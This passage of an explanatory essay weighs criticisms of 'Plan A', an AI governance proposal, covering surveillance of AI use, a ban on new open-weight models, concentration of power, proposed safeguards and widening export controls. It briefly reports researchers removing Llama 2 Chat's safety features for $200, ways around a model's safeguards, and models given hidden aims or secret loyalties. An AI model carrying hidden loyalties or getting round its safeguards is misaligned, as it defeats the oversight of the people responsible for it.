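More importantly, the writer argued that governments could drop the privacy rules and keep the rest of the agreement. Kokotajlo replied that governments could also become more authoritarian without an agreement, and that surveillance would probably be worse if fewer companies and countries had frontier AI. He thought the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private computing.

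People already have less privacy than they may think. Before a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated whether to report the killer's conversations with ChatGPT to the police, according to Alexander. The US government can also demand stored conversations, but one commenter pointed out that it currently must have a reason to suspect wrongdoing and give that reason to the company. Direct access through the hardware would remove this check, which would be a loss even for people whose conversations nobody reads.

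### The ban on new open-weight models

Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search people's computers for the existing ones, but Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models have enabled new research and given more people access to powerful tools, but that developers can't recall them and users can remove their safeguards. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics processor.

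Alexander suspects that open-weight models may disappear anyway. The latest ones already cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may be unwilling to give away models that cost $10 billion. He also expects governments to act once open-weight models become as good at hacking as the closed models that now need special safeguards.

Critics think the models matter even to people who never use them. A medium-sized company can run one on its own servers, and customers can choose a provider that promises not to look at their data. Some compare this to encryption: if enough people use encryption, a government can't treat its users as suspicious, and everyone else can switch to it if they start to fear surveillance. The argument would be stronger if more people ran their own models, but there could be enough companies that want to protect their data for it to hold.

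Plan A would make developers publish their research instead of their finished models. In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project argues that it is easier to check training code and data for hidden aims than to check a model's parameters. A reader replied that most current methods for examining models need the parameters. Another noted that as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, training code and data reveal less about what a model has learned. The AI Futures Project conceded that most of the training data would stay secret, so outsiders could check it only with the help of AI.

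Published research would help other companies compete with the leaders, but a charity or small firm that can't afford to train a model would still have to rent AI from one of them.

### Who would hold the power

thedavidsj's main fear is that whoever controlled the world's computing would be able to stay in power permanently. Strict controls require strong powers of enforcement, and the economy would depend on the thing being controlled. thedavidsj considers this especially dangerous while democracy is weakening, and thinks the controls would probably create more risk than they removed. The essay doesn't estimate either risk, so readers who are more worried about AI or less worried about governments could reasonably disagree.

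Even without a powerful control body, an unrestricted race could concentrate power, perhaps in a company that nobody elected. Alexander describes a future in which one company builds the best AI and gradually takes over the income now paid to workers. Its government might seize the company, merge with it or be overthrown by it. A METR staff member warns in *Total research transparency would be nice* that a small lead could quickly become overwhelming if AI improves fast enough. In *Advanced AI*, the Centre for Future Generations expects power to concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners, at the expense of Europe in particular.

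Governments already have considerable power over AI companies. In June 2026 the United States used an export control to take Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, offline. According to ChinaTalk, this followed a phone call in which Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the Trump administration about ways around the model's safeguards. The reasons were still unclear when the hosts recorded their next episode. Alexander says officials feared that people would use the model for hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return after Anthropic promised more safeguards. The AI Futures Project argues that under Plan A outsiders could have checked whether Fable was really more dangerous than its rivals. A critic replied that a government that uses such powers now loses political support and may be defeated in court. Making their use routine would therefore still increase the government's power.

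Plan A tries to limit this power mainly by making research public. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains how:

- Developers would publish nearly all their code, experiments and documentation, but keep the parameters and some of the data secret.
- Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and have the same access as the companies' own researchers.
- American and Chinese monitors would record each step of training, which would make it hard to give a model a secret loyalty to a company or a government.

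Competitors could then catch up quickly. Alexander reports a forecast that by 2035, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading developer's compute. Companies would also have less reason to race, because they would have to share any new method immediately.

Openness would also help secret projects. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of new algorithms would leak under this system, compared with 47% if auditors filtered what came out and 14% if researchers had to stay inside secure sites. It accepts the extra leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. To protect model parameters, it would limit the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second. At that speed, one terabyte, about the size of today's best open models, would take 12 days to leave, so models of that size,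 at least, would need other protections too.

But publishing algorithms doesn't spread control over chips. Companies that know every method would still need permits to use enough compute, and the United States and China could still halt each other's chips. The critic who raised the privacy problem found no clear procedure for settling disputes before one country halted the other's chips. In the scenario, a majority of countries, weighted by bargaining power, judges whether a training practice is unsafe. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* adds that every check in the plan eventually relies on someone's judgement under great pressure, and that the plan sets no standard of conduct for the people making those judgements.

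A commenter doubted that any plan short of a ban on AI research that needs a lot of compute could avoid the problem, because the officials carrying out a plan to spread power could always choose a similar one that keeps the power for themselves. Alexander similarly worries that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and never require open research.

The amount of computing power a government could seize would also grow during the pause. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* notes that total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 in the scenario, and another 100-fold by 2040. If a government seized the chips on its territory at the end of the pause, it might control thousands of times as much computing power as it could have seized at the start. Stopping chip production would avoid this, although hidden chips would then matter more.

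### Which safeguards might help

Sastry and colleagues recognise that controls on compute could threaten privacy and concentrate power. Besides exempting small-scale computing, they recommend four safeguards:

- Regulators should collect as little information as possible. They might eventually receive only a yes or no on whether a computation followed the rules.
- Governments should restrict compute in advance only when the possible harm is too large for anyone to compensate for afterwards. Fines and lawsuits can deal with the rest.
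- Officials should review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, and loosen them as well as tighten them.
- The law should limit what regulators may demand and from whom. It should also provide for appeals to a court, protection for whistleblowers, independent inspectors within the agency and public reports.

These safeguards would help most against the ordinary abuses of a democratic government, such as an official favouring one company or asking for more information than necessary. They would help much less against the danger that thedavidsj describes, because a government that wanted to stay in power permanently could ignore the courts or replace the inspectors. An international body would have an additional problem, since no court can force the United States or China to obey. The yes-or-no check would protect privacy the most, but it is essentially the technique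 that thedavidsj looked for and couldn't find.

### Whether narrow limits stay narrow

Some supporters think early, narrow limits would prevent harsher ones later. This is partly why Scher and colleagues want a treaty before anyone builds a model that is dangerous to run. Slowing research now would also delay the point at which an ordinary computer could train a dangerous model, so officials would have less reason to restrict laptops.

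Alexander expects governments to adopt many of Plan A's restrictions anyway, and for worse reasons. For example, they might ban open-weight models because schoolchildren had used one to make fake pictures of their classmates, and do nothing to spread power in return. He would take small, reversible steps now and wait to take stronger measures until the danger is clearer.

Opponents reply that narrow limits tend to widen. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces how US export controls grew from advanced AI chips to related technologies, and lists four more bills meant to close the remaining gaps. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* noted growing congressional interest in restricting access to chips over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access, described earlier, took effect on 19 November.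 Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains why limits keep widening. It expects people to get around any single control, so it recommends adding compute thresholds and controls on who can use finished models.

Governments sometimes loosen restrictions on computing. The United States repeatedly relaxed its export rules on fast computers in the 1990s, and in January 2026 it made it easier to sell H200s to China. In both cases companies wanted the sales, and officials could accept that the other country would get somewhat better machines. A long pause on frontier AI would face the same commercial pressure to loosen its limits, but more efficient training would create pressure to tighten them. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, a limit of 100,000 chips would have to fall to about 400 within five years to give the same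 protection. By then it would apply to many universities and ordinary businesses that the original limit didn't cover.
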